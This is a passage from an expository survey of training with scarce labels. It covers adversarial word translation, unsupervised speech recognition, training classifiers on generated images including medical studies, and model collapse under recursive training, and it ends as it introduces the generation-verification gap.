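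Adjusting for hubs can change which translation is chosen. Suppose a source word has a similarity of 0.70 to a hub and 0.65 to a more isolated word. The average similarities are 0.50 for the source word, 0.65 for the hub and 0.45 for the isolated word. Doubling each candidate's similarity to the source word, then subtracting both words' averages, gives 0.25 for the hub and 0.35 for the isolated word, so the isolated word is chosen.

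The table shows how often the top-ranked candidate, out of 200,000, was a correct translation, in percent. All three columns use the hub correction.

| From English to | With a 5,000-word dictionary | Adversarial stage only | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| German | 73.5 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 18.6 | 28.2 |

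The method did as well as the dictionary for Spanish and German, and it may have had a small advantage because refinement could draw on more than 5,000 words. The dictionary was clearly better for Russian and Chinese.

The choice of text also had a large effect on accuracy. From English to Italian, it was 66.2% with embeddings trained on Wikipedia but 45.1% with older embeddings trained on general web pages, and Conneau and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the text. Different language editions of Wikipedia cover many of the same subjects, so they are partly matched before training starts, although nobody has paired their sentences.

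### Where word translation breaks down

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tried the same method on more languages. It reached 45% accuracy from English to Hungarian and 47% to Polish, but less than 0.1% to Finnish, Estonian and Greek. Accuracy for Finnish was still zero with a collection of 1.7 billion Finnish words. Finnish and Estonian express much of their grammar through word endings, and the researchers suspected that this gives their embeddings a different shape from English ones. Estonian and Finnish have similar grammar, and translation from Estonian to Finnish reached 30%.

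The method also failed for English and Spanish when the two languages' embeddings were trained under different conditions. Accuracy fell to almost zero when one language's embeddings came from parliamentary debates and the other's from medical texts or Wikipedia. It fell from 82% to zero when the researchers trained the Spanish embeddings with a different algorithm, although the new embeddings captured similarities in meaning between Spanish words about as well as the old ones.

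Differences in shape do not explain all the failures. In about one run in ten, Finnish, Estonian and Greek did roughly as well as Turkish, which normally scored 33%, so a usable rotation existed but adversarial training seldom found it. Reducing the embeddings to 40 numbers also raised Finnish to 15% and Greek to 24%, but lowered Spanish to 50%.

Søgaard and colleagues then tried a much simpler method. They used words spelled the same in both languages, such as names, as a starting dictionary and went straight to refinement. This gave 28% for Finnish, 31% for Estonian and 43% for Greek, and slightly beat the adversarial method for Spanish. The Greek result suggests that identical spellings can be useful even for languages with different alphabets, contrary to what Conneau and colleagues had assumed. Identical spellings need no human labelling either, so the adversarial stage saved no labels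 for these languages.

### Recognising speech without transcripts

Training a speech recogniser normally takes hundreds or thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which most languages lack. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) introduced wav2vec-U, which learns from recordings and unrelated text. It works with phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, such as the three in "cat".

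1. A network called wav2vec 2.0, which has learned from 53,200 hours of untranscribed English by filling in hidden sounds, computes features for every 20 milliseconds of speech.
2. A program sorts these features into 128 clusters and starts a new segment whenever the cluster changes. It averages the features within each segment, then averages neighbouring segments in pairs, because most segments are shorter than a phoneme.
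3. The generator, a small network with about 90,000 parameters, gives the probability of each phoneme for every segment. Neighbouring segments with the same most likely phoneme count as one.
4. Separately, a pronunciation tool converts ordinary text into phonemes, and the program adds markers for silence.
5. The discriminator receives phoneme sequences from the generator and from the text, and learns to tell them apart.

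This resembles breaking a substitution cipher. English words can start with the sounds "st" but never with "ng", so a generator that confused "t" with "ng" would produce sequences that English text doesn't contain. The discriminator can detect such errors without transcripts of the speech. Extra loss terms encourage the generator to use the full range of phonemes and to produce similar outputs for neighbouring segments.

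The GAN then labels the recordings, and the researchers use those labels to train a hidden Markov model, an older kind of speech recogniser. That model relabels the recordings, and the researchers use the new labels to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0.

*Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) simplified the system by removing the segmenting step. The table compares the word error rates of both versions with those of supervised systems of the time on recordings of English audiobooks. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

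| System | Transcribed speech | Clear recordings | Harder recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment (2019) | 960 hours | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Conformer (2020) | 960 hours | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (2020) | 960 hours | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| wav2vec-U, GAN only | None | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| wav2vec-U, after self-training | None | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| wav2vec-U, with a stronger language model | None | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| wav2vec-U 2.0, GAN only | None | 9.9 | 13.9 |
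| wav2vec-U 2.0, after self-training | None | 3.7 | 6.3 |

Trained without transcripts, wav2vec-U almost matched a leading supervised system from two years earlier. The fairest comparison is with wav2vec 2.0, which uses the same pretrained network but learns from transcripts. On harder recordings, wav2vec-U had an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 3.3% for wav2vec 2.0. In six other European languages, the newer version of wav2vec-U averaged 15.3% error, compared with 10.0% for supervised systems trained on 161 to 2,000 hours of transcribed speech.

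The GAN needed little unlabelled data. When Baevski and colleagues trained it on 9.6 hours of speech and 3,000 sentences of text, it did as well as with 960 hours and about 31 million sentences. This is encouraging for languages with few recordings, although wav2vec 2.0 had already learned from far more speech.

### What speech recognition still needs

wav2vec-U needs a pronunciation tool, and people with knowledge of the language have to create one. Liu and colleagues tried using letters instead of phonemes on recordings of a single English speaker, and word error rose from 14.4% to 64.0%. English spelling is irregular, so the penalty might be smaller in other languages. But many languages without transcribed speech also lack pronunciation tools, and those are the languages that would benefit most from the method.

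The generator's output also has to resemble the text in ways unrelated to meaning. English speech has about ten phonemes per second. When Liu and colleagues removed one averaging step, the generator's output rate doubled from 14 to 28 per second and training failed completely. Training worked again when they slowed the generator back to 14. They also warn that a generator could get past the discriminator by producing common phoneme sequences, whatever the recording contained. To discourage this, they gave it a second task of predicting which of 64 simple sound clusters each moment of the recording belonged to. This tied the output to the recording and reduced the phoneme error from 15.9% to 13.6%.

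Earlier systems relied on labels more directly. *Analyzing the Robustness of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2021) notes that the first GAN-based recogniser needed people to mark where each phoneme began and ended. Its successor found the boundaries automatically, but its developers told Baevski and colleagues that they had used labelled data to choose its settings.

### Choosing the best run without labels

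As in the benchmark experiments, choosing settings or which run to keep can use labels that nobody counts. All the main methods except SimGAN included a way to avoid this.

Baevski and colleagues trained 40 wav2vec-U models per language and scored each one by how plausible its phoneme sequences were and how much of the phoneme range it used. On a small English dataset, choosing a model by this score instead of by labels raised the phoneme error by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Conneau and colleagues scored models by the average similarity between common words and their supposed translations, and this score closely followed the true accuracy during training.

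For product reviews, Ganin and colleagues checked the adapted classifier by using it to label the target examples, training a second classifier on those predicted labels, and testing the second classifier on source examples whose true labels they knew. This check could miss the swap of cats and dogs, because if the second classifier also pairs source cats with target dogs, the two mistakes cancel and it scores perfectly. The researchers found that starting the second classifier from the first one's parameters gave better accuracy, but doing so probably also makes it more likely to repeat the swap.

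Like the discriminator, these scores mostly measure how well two collections match. They work when a good match is usually a correct one, and only labelled test data can show whether that is true for a new task.

Labels also influenced the design of wav2vec-U. Baevski and colleagues used transcripts to train a supervised phoneme recogniser on each of wav2vec 2.0's 24 layers, then took the features from layer 15, which had the lowest error. The same layer worked well in eight languages, so a new language may not need this test.

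### How much the adversarial stage contributes

In both translation and speech, adversarial training provides a rough first solution, and later stages improve it without a discriminator. Self-training removed nearly two-thirds of wav2vec-U's errors on harder recordings. It also reduced the newer version's advantage over the older one from 4.1 percentage points to 0.2.

Non-adversarial methods can also supply the rough first solution. In *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, Hoshen and Wolf (2018) aligned the overall spread of the two clouds of words, then repeatedly matched words and realigned the clouds. They reported better accuracy than recent adversarial methods, while avoiding those methods' long training times and sensitivity to settings. Adversarial matching stayed in use longer for speech. *Improving Cascaded Unsupervised Speech Translation with Denoising Back-translation*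 (2023) still presents the two versions of wav2vec-U as the latest advances in speech recognition without transcripts.

Self-training is also a small test of whether a system can keep improving on its own output. On the small English dataset, one round with a hidden Markov model cut wav2vec-U's phoneme error from 16.6% to 13.5%, but a second round only reached 13.4%. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 directly on the GAN's labels gave 12.0%, and repeating it brought no improvement. Baevski and colleagues blamed overfitting, since a network with more than 300 million parameters can learn the mistakes in its own labels. The best result, 11.3%, came from one round with the hidden Markov model followed by one round of fine-tuning.

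## Training on generated examples: experiments and medical studies

SimGAN got its labels from a simulator, which recorded the gaze direction of every eye it drew. Few subjects have such a simulator. A generator trained on labelled images can take its place, because the program chooses the class of each new image and therefore knows its label. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train a generator on labelled images, giving it a class as well as random noise, so that it learns to make images of a chosen class.
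2. Generate new images and label each one with the class that the program chose.
3. Train a classifier on the generated images, either alone or together with real ones.
4. Test the classifier on real images that neither network has trained on.

The generator usually learns from the same labels that the classifier could have learned from directly, and sampling adds no information to them. Sricharan, Bala and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-supervised Conditional GANs*, used MNIST with only 20 labelled digits. A generator trained on those 20 alone made the requested digit about 99% of the time, but only by copying the originals. The researchers then split the discriminator in two. One part judged whether an image looked real and learned from all the images, while the other judged whether the label fitted and learned only from the 20 labelled ones. The new generator produced varied handwriting because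 of the unlabelled images, but its class information still came from 20 examples, and about 10% of its images showed the wrong digit, compared with 1.5% for a generator trained on every label.

### Replacing ImageNet with a GAN's output

ImageNet has enough labels to train a strong generator, so it allows a fairer test of whether generated images can stand in for real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every training photograph with an image of the same class from BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN. They trained a standard ResNet-50 classifier on the replacements and tested it on real photographs. It was right 42.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the same network trained on real photographs. The correct class was among its top five guesses 65.9% of the time, down from 91.5%. (The paper's abstract attaches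 the two relative drops to the wrong measures.)

The drop in accuracy varied by class. The classifier misclassified every real photograph of a balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula, but it did slightly better than the original on six classes, including red foxes and strawberries.

Image quality scores did not predict this. VQ-VAE-2, a generator with no discriminator, had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.1, far worse than BigGAN-deep's 11.8, yet a classifier trained on its images reached 54.8% accuracy. Variety seems to matter more than image quality here. Restricting BigGAN-deep's random noise to a narrow range makes its images cleaner but more uniform, and at the narrowest setting tested, the accuracy of a classifier trained on them fell to 5.1%.

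In another test, Ravuri and Vinyals kept the real photographs and added generated ones, amounting to 25%, 50% or 100% of the original set. The uniform images did best, but they raised top-five accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, from 93.0%. All the other generated images made the classifier worse. Perhaps added images mainly need to be clear, because the real photographs already provide the variety.

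### Diffusion models, and captions from elsewhere

A diffusion model generates images without a discriminator. During training, a program adds noise to real images and a network learns to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step.

In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) started from Imagen, a Google diffusion model already trained on a large collection of captioned images. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet's labelled photographs and repeated the replacement test. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on real photographs.

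| Training images | What the generator learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | ImageNet | 54.8% |
| CDM, an earlier diffusion model | ImageNet | 63.0% |
| Imagen, 256 pixels wide | Captioned images, then ImageNet | 65.0% |
| Imagen, 1,024 pixels wide | Captioned images, then ImageNet | 69.2% |

CDM closed about two-thirds of the gap between BigGAN-deep and real photographs without any outside data. At the same image size, Imagen's captioned images added two more points. Larger images added another four, and the final stage that enlarged them had learned entirely from images outside ImageNet. The generators also differ in size and design, so this breakdown is rough, but most of the improvement since 2019 seems to have come from better generators rather than captions.

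Real and generated images together beat real images alone. With 1.2 million of each, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2% under a longer training schedule. Stronger classifiers gained less, and one that already scored 82.8% gained only 0.3 points. More generated images did not help either. Doubling them to 2.4 million cut ResNet-50's gain to 1.1 points, and with 10.8 million the classifier was 2.7 points worse than with no generated images at all. (Very small images, 64 pixels wide, were an exception, and accuracy kept rising.)

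This experiment did not reduce the need for labels, because the generator and the classifier both used all of ImageNet's labels. Azizi and colleagues also chose some of the generator's settings using the same 50,000 photographs as for the final scores, which may have raised those scores slightly. They did not try adding images from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of the 1.8-point gain came from data outside ImageNet.

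Geng, Hsieh and colleagues tested the value of outside data more directly in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024). Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. A researcher who needs pictures of an aircraft model can generate them with Stable Diffusion or search LAION-2B for real pictures whose captions name the model. Neither method requires new annotation, because the prompt or the caption supplies the label.

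The team fine-tuned a pretrained image network on either generated or retrieved images, then tested its features with a linear probe. On aircraft model classification, accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after training on the same number of retrieved images. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks. On ImageNet, generated images sometimes lowered accuracy where retrieved ones raised it.

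A study whose only baseline was the untouched network would have reported a gain of 3.8 points and credited the generator, although retrieving images from the captioned collection could have provided a gain of 17.8 points. Retrieval, however, requires access to a collection that contains suitable images. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion, once adapted to real medical scans, produced better training images than the medical pictures in LAION-2B.

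### Better-looking images, worse training sets

The output of image generators has not become better training data by default since 2022, though the generators have improved greatly. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on those images. The table shows five of the models.

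| Training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

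The last column shows that the classifier learned Qwen-Image's pictures almost perfectly, so the training itself worked. But those pictures covered too little of what real photographs contain. Newer models tend to put the object in the centre, in full view, against a plain or blurred background. The pictures also had errors in fine texture, which hurt the classifier more than errors in overall shape did.

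Detailed prompts helped a great deal, especially with the newest models. To write them, Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences. This method requires the real photographs, already sorted by class, that the generated set was supposed to replace. The team also used every generator as released, without fine-tuning. Azizi and colleagues reported that Imagen, too, gave very poor results without fine-tuning when prompted only with short class descriptions.

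Images from more recent generators still differ from real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) examines four of these generators, including FLUX.2 and HunyuanImage 3.0, using prompts based on descriptions of real photographs. A neural network could easily tell the generated images from real ones, although people find this hard. The paper also constructs classifiers that do well on generated images and badly on real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, and ordinarily trained classifiers with higher error on generated images tended to have higher error on real ones. Generated images can therefore be used to estimate roughly how well a classifier works, but people still have to label real images to confirm it.

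### DatasetGAN: labelling the generator instead of the images

The experiments so far labelled each whole image with a single word. Generated examples look more promising when the label is an outline around every part of an object, because these outlines take a long time to draw. In *DatasetGAN*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021) produced thousands of these labels from a few dozen annotated images.

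Zhang and colleagues began with StyleGAN, a GAN that generates very realistic images of one kind of thing, such as cars or faces, and that had been trained on unlabelled photographs. As StyleGAN builds an image, its layers compute features for each location, and the researchers collected these into a list of 5,056 numbers per pixel. A skilled annotator then outlined the parts in generated images of 16 cars, 16 faces, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms. The researchers used these labels to train ten small networks to predict which part a pixel belonged to, such as "headlight", from its features, and took the majority vote of their predictions.

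A few images are enough because every pixel is a training example. Sixteen car images of 512 by 384 pixels contain about 3.1 million labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are too alike to count as independent examples, but the small networks can use features that StyleGAN has already learned. If those features are similar for headlights on different cars, the small networks only need to learn which features go with which label. The two-ring example in the theory section worked the same way.

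From then on, every image that StyleGAN generates comes with a label for each pixel. The team generated 10,000 images, discarded the 10% on which the small networks disagreed most, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the rest. Doubling the set to 20,000 made little difference.

The table compares the result with two other ways of using the same annotated images. One fine-tunes a network pretrained on a large labelled dataset of everyday scenes. The other is semi-supervised and also uses StyleGAN's unlabelled training photographs. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true parts, in percent. If a predicted wheel and the true wheel each cover 100 pixels and share 80, together they cover 120 pixels, so the overlap is 80/120, or 67%.

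| Subject | Annotated images | Fine-tuning | Semi-supervised | DatasetGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 12 parts | 16 | 24.9 | 28.7 | 45.6 |
| Faces, 34 parts | 16 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 53.5 |
| Birds, 11 parts | 30 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| Cats, 16 parts | 30 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| Bedrooms, 19 kinds of object | 40 | 22.5 | 30.2 | 36.8 |

The two competing methods were at a disadvantage because they learned from annotated generated images but were tested on real photographs. Training the semi-supervised method on 16 annotated photographs of real cars instead raised its score to 34.8, still well below 45.6.

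The evidence for DatasetGAN is weaker when it is compared with full supervision. On a simpler car test with five parts, DatasetGAN scored 57.7 with 25 annotated images, while a network trained on 2,600 labelled photographs scored 59.4. DatasetGAN was slightly ahead, at 55.7 to 54.3, on cars from a different collection that neither had trained on. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the method as comparable to fully supervised ones, but this is true only for cars. DatasetGAN located 60.6% of points on a bird's body to within the loosest tolerance, compared with 77.5% for full supervision.

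The tests for faces, birds, cats and bedrooms used only 20 photographs each, and the team used some of these to decide which version of the network to keep. DatasetGAN also inherits its generator's flaws. StyleGAN's birds had blurred or missing legs, which the annotator complained about, so the segmentation network hardly learned to find legs. The method also needs a good generator for the subject, and training the one for birds took 48,000 photographs.

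### Liver lesions

Hospitals have more reason than most to want generated examples. *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation*, a scoping review, lists three obstacles to training classifiers: privacy rules, the cost of expert annotation and the scarcity of images of rare diseases.

*GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, by Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018), is a widely known early study. It used CT images of 182 liver lesions from one Israeli hospital: 53 cysts, 64 metastases (cancers that have spread from elsewhere) and 65 haemangiomas, which are benign. A radiologist had outlined every lesion, and a biopsy or later follow-up had established the diagnosis. The team divided the patients into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the groups so that every lesion was tested once.

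With only the original images, the classifier was right 57% of the time. Ordinary augmentation, which adds rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies, raised this to 78.6%, and adding more copies didn't improve it further. The team then trained a separate GAN for each type of lesion and added 3,000 generated images to the 5,000 already in each training set. Average sensitivity, the share of lesions of each type that the classifier recognised, rose from 78.6% to 85.7%. Average specificity, the share of lesions of other types that it correctly kept out of a category, rose from 88.4% to 92.4%.

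The number of lesions classified correctly rose from 143 to 156. Most of the improvement came from a fall in the number of metastases mistaken for haemangiomas, from 18 to 10. Doctors would most want to avoid this mistake, but the net change of 13 lesions is hard to interpret because the published tables don't show how many individual classifications changed. The tables are consistent with the generated images correcting 13 errors and causing none, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. They are also consistent with the images correcting 33 errors and causing 20, in which case a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

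Frid-Adar and colleagues also tried six amounts of generated images and two GAN designs, and their main figure is the best of these results, all measured on the same lesions. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the benefit. The study was otherwise more careful than many later ones, since it used ordinary augmentation as the baseline and never divided a patient's images between the training and test sets.

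The GANs were trained on the same 120 or so lesions as the classifier, with no unlabelled scans or outside data. If the gain is real, it must come from how the generator blends and varies those lesions, which makes the method a more elaborate form of augmentation. The classifier became more accurate but still used all 182 diagnoses, and the study did not test whether it could have matched the old accuracy with fewer.

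### What 160 medical studies found

Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 medical imaging studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. About three-quarters used GANs, and 28 used diffusion models. Classifiers and segmentation networks trained only on generated images generally did worse than those trained on real ones. For segmentation, the median change in the Dice score, which measures overlap between predicted and reference regions, was −10.2%.

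Adding generated images to real ones usually helped. The median improvement was 4.3% for accuracy, 5.3% for sensitivity, 1.5% for specificity and 1.2% for the Dice score. These are relative changes, so a 4.3% improvement would raise accuracy from 80% to 83.4%.

Even these modest figures probably overstate what generated images contribute. The review measures gains against training on the original images and treats ordinary augmentation as a separate category. In the liver study, ordinary augmentation added three times as many points of accuracy as the GAN did afterwards. If researchers skip ordinary augmentation, they can credit a GAN with gains that simply flipping the images would have produced.

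Leakage can also produce a misleading gain. If researchers train a generator on all their patients and then set some aside for testing, the generator can put near-copies of the test images into the training set, with the correct diagnosis attached. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues listed the separation between generation and validation data among the studies' weaknesses. They judged 60 of the 160 studies to have a low overall risk of bias, 67 to raise some concerns and 33 to raise serious ones. These counts are approximate, because their two assessors initially agreed on only 55% of individual ratings. More than 80% of the studies left out the sample sizes or measures of variation needed to combine their results, so the medians give small studies the same weight as large ones.

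The review calls for rigorous external validation, meaning tests on patients from elsewhere. This is especially important for generated images, because a GAN trained at one hospital also learns the style of images its scanners produce. Adding more images in that style could raise the score on local patients without improving it on patients at another hospital.

Small samples remain common. *Synthetic data augmentation for CT-based emphysema subtype classification* compares generated images with ordinary augmentation, which many studies do not do, but it had only 168 image patches from 39 patients. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample limits both their generators and their ability to detect differences. They did not test diffusion models, and they cite other work in which adapting a large pretrained generator to each class improved classification on medical datasets of a few thousand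 images.

### When generated examples save labels

The evidence supports using generated examples to save labels when two conditions hold. The generator must have already learned the subject from many images that nobody had to label for the task, and a few annotations must be enough to label everything it produces. The case is strongest for labels that take a long time to draw, such as the outlines in DatasetGAN. A generator trained only on the classifier's labelled images may improve accuracy a little, but researchers should first try ordinary augmentation and, where a suitable collection exists, search it for real captioned images.

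How much time this saves depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues compare their five hours of annotation with the 3,200 hours it would take to annotate 10,000 images by hand. But in the car tests, 10,000 generated images were only about as useful for training as 2,600 real ones.

Suppose that annotating a car takes 20 minutes, about as long as a face took in the DatasetGAN study, and that annotators earn $30 an hour. The computing price is also an assumption.

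| Cost | Real photographs | DatasetGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Annotating training images | 2,600 images: $26,000 | 25 images: $250 |
| Annotating 300 real images for tuning and testing | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Generating 10,000 images at 9 seconds each, at $2 an hour | – | $50 |
| Total | $29,000 | $3,300 |

DatasetGAN needs about a hundredth as many training labels but still costs about a ninth as much, because almost all of its remaining cost is for labelling real images to tune and test the network. The calculation assumes that a suitable generator already exists. If collecting photographs and training one cost more than $25,700, labelling the 2,600 cars by hand would be cheaper, unless the same generator could serve several tasks.

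## Repeated training on a system's own output

DatasetGAN trained a network on generated images only once. A self-improving system would have to repeat such training, with each version learning from the previous version's output. Repetition can also make a system worse, because each version learns its predecessor's errors.

A bell curve is enough to show how. Draw n numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw n fresh numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Fitting means calculating the numbers' average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true centre, so the expected variance shrinks in each round by the factor

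1 − 1/n

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left. Most runs end with less than that, because a few runs that keep much more of the variance raise the average. Half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes each round's variance estimate correct on average, but the curve still narrows over many rounds. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, the two changes average zero, but the variance ends at 75% of its starting value (1.5 × 0.5). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance shrinks to zero if the rounds continue forever with a fixed sample size. The curve's centre also drifts, and after 100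 rounds with n = 100, its average squared distance from the starting point equals the original variance.

Rare things disappear first. If a word occurs once in a text of a million words, and a program draws a new million words at the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. For a word that occurs five times, the chance is 0.7%. A lost word can never return, because later rounds of training use only texts without it. Shumailov and colleagues named this kind of decline model collapse. In the early stage a model loses rare cases, and in the late stage its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

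Sampling error alone does damage slowly. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that with n examples per round, a bell curve takes roughly n rounds to lose its spread, which would be about a million rounds with a million examples. It also shows that the time it takes for a word to disappear is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred. Experiments with neural networks have found damage within ten rounds, so most of it probably comes from the other two sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues list: a network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit that the network could represent.

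### Language models and image generators

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, and the next model was trained on those continuations. The team measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the average perplexity from 115 to 34, which is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

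Later models still learned something about the task, but they did worse. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 8 points or of more than 20. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original data.

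In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran similar loops with image generators, training each new one from scratch. They trained StyleGAN2, a GAN, on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on MNIST digits. When every training image came from earlier generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance rose and the images became less varied in every case. Faint cross-hatched marks in StyleGAN2's faces grew stronger with each generation, and the diffusion model's digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

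A discriminator does not prevent this, because from the second round on, its "real" images are the previous generator's output. If a new generator left out the cross-hatching, the discriminator could more easily distinguish its images from the "real" ones.

Selecting good-looking images still leads to a loss of variety. Alemohammad and colleagues restricted the generators to their more typical outputs, as people often do to get cleaner pictures. Image quality stayed the same or improved, but variety fell faster, and the digits converged towards a single version of each numeral. Variety may also have fallen faster for this reason in the experiment with Wikipedia articles, because the models chose their continuations by searching for highly probable text.

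### Keeping the original data

In these loops, generated data replaced most or all of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each round adds its output to the original data and the output of earlier rounds.

They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, in which a program predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. It learns the weights from T examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². The expected error after n rounds is

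error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × multiplier

and the multiplier depends on what happens to the old data.

| Training data in round n | Multiplier | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated set only | n | 10 | 100 | None |
| Generated data only, n times as much | about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Original data and all generated sets | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

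In the last row, the noise added in round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the pool, so it moves the weights by 1/i as much. Squaring gives 1/i², and the sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round 100, only 1% of the pool is original, but the error is still less than two-thirds above its starting value.

In this setting, keeping the data prevents collapse, but the error never falls below its starting point. A program trained only on the original examples would have a lower error in every later round.

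Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the original data was machine-generated. Test error rose when newly generated stories replaced the existing ones in each round, but stayed level or fell slightly when they were added to the existing ones. The larger pool also meant more training steps, which may explain the slight drop in error. The extra steps don't explain why error didn't rise, because models trained on equally large pools with none of the original stories still got worse.

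The results for other data were less uniform. With accumulation, the error of a diffusion model for molecular shapes stayed roughly constant over eight rounds. The error of an image generator trained on celebrity faces kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures.

Alemohammad and colleagues had found much the same with StyleGAN2. When they kept every real face and added a growing pool of generated ones, the images still got worse, but more slowly. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, which seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Much of the conflict comes from definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the real data as failure, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit. The multiplier in the last row of the table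 rises in every round but never passes 1.64, so only Alemohammad and colleagues would count it as failure.

### Which setting resembles practice

Developers have little reason to throw away old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The accumulation scenario is therefore closer to practice than the replacement scenario, but it is still too pessimistic because it leaves out new human writing and any filtering of the generated material.

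Alemohammad and colleagues also tested a loop that received fresh real data in every round, which resembles repeated collection from the web. Performance settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and generated data, not on the quality of the first model. In a simulation with bell curves, a moderate amount of generated data helped because it carried information from real samples used in earlier rounds. When the generator was biased towards typical outputs, too much generated data did harm, and the safe amount did not grow with the amount of real data.

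Recent work mostly treats the severe results as a worst case. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Schaeffer, a co-author of the accumulation study, and other colleagues argued in 2025 that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the effect may be weaker in realistic training. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies found that the error stayed bounded when the original data remained in the training pool, but that researchers have paid little attention to the long-term effects of models learning from one another.

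Researchers haven't settled whether adding real data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of "model collapse" in the literature, so results that use different meanings may not contradict each other.

### Judging answers better than producing them

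The loops so far trained on generated material without checking whether it was any good. A loop has a chance of improving if it keeps the good outputs and discards the bad ones, and a model may be able to do some of this sorting itself if it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap:

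gap = average score after weighting answers by the model's judgement − average score of all its answers

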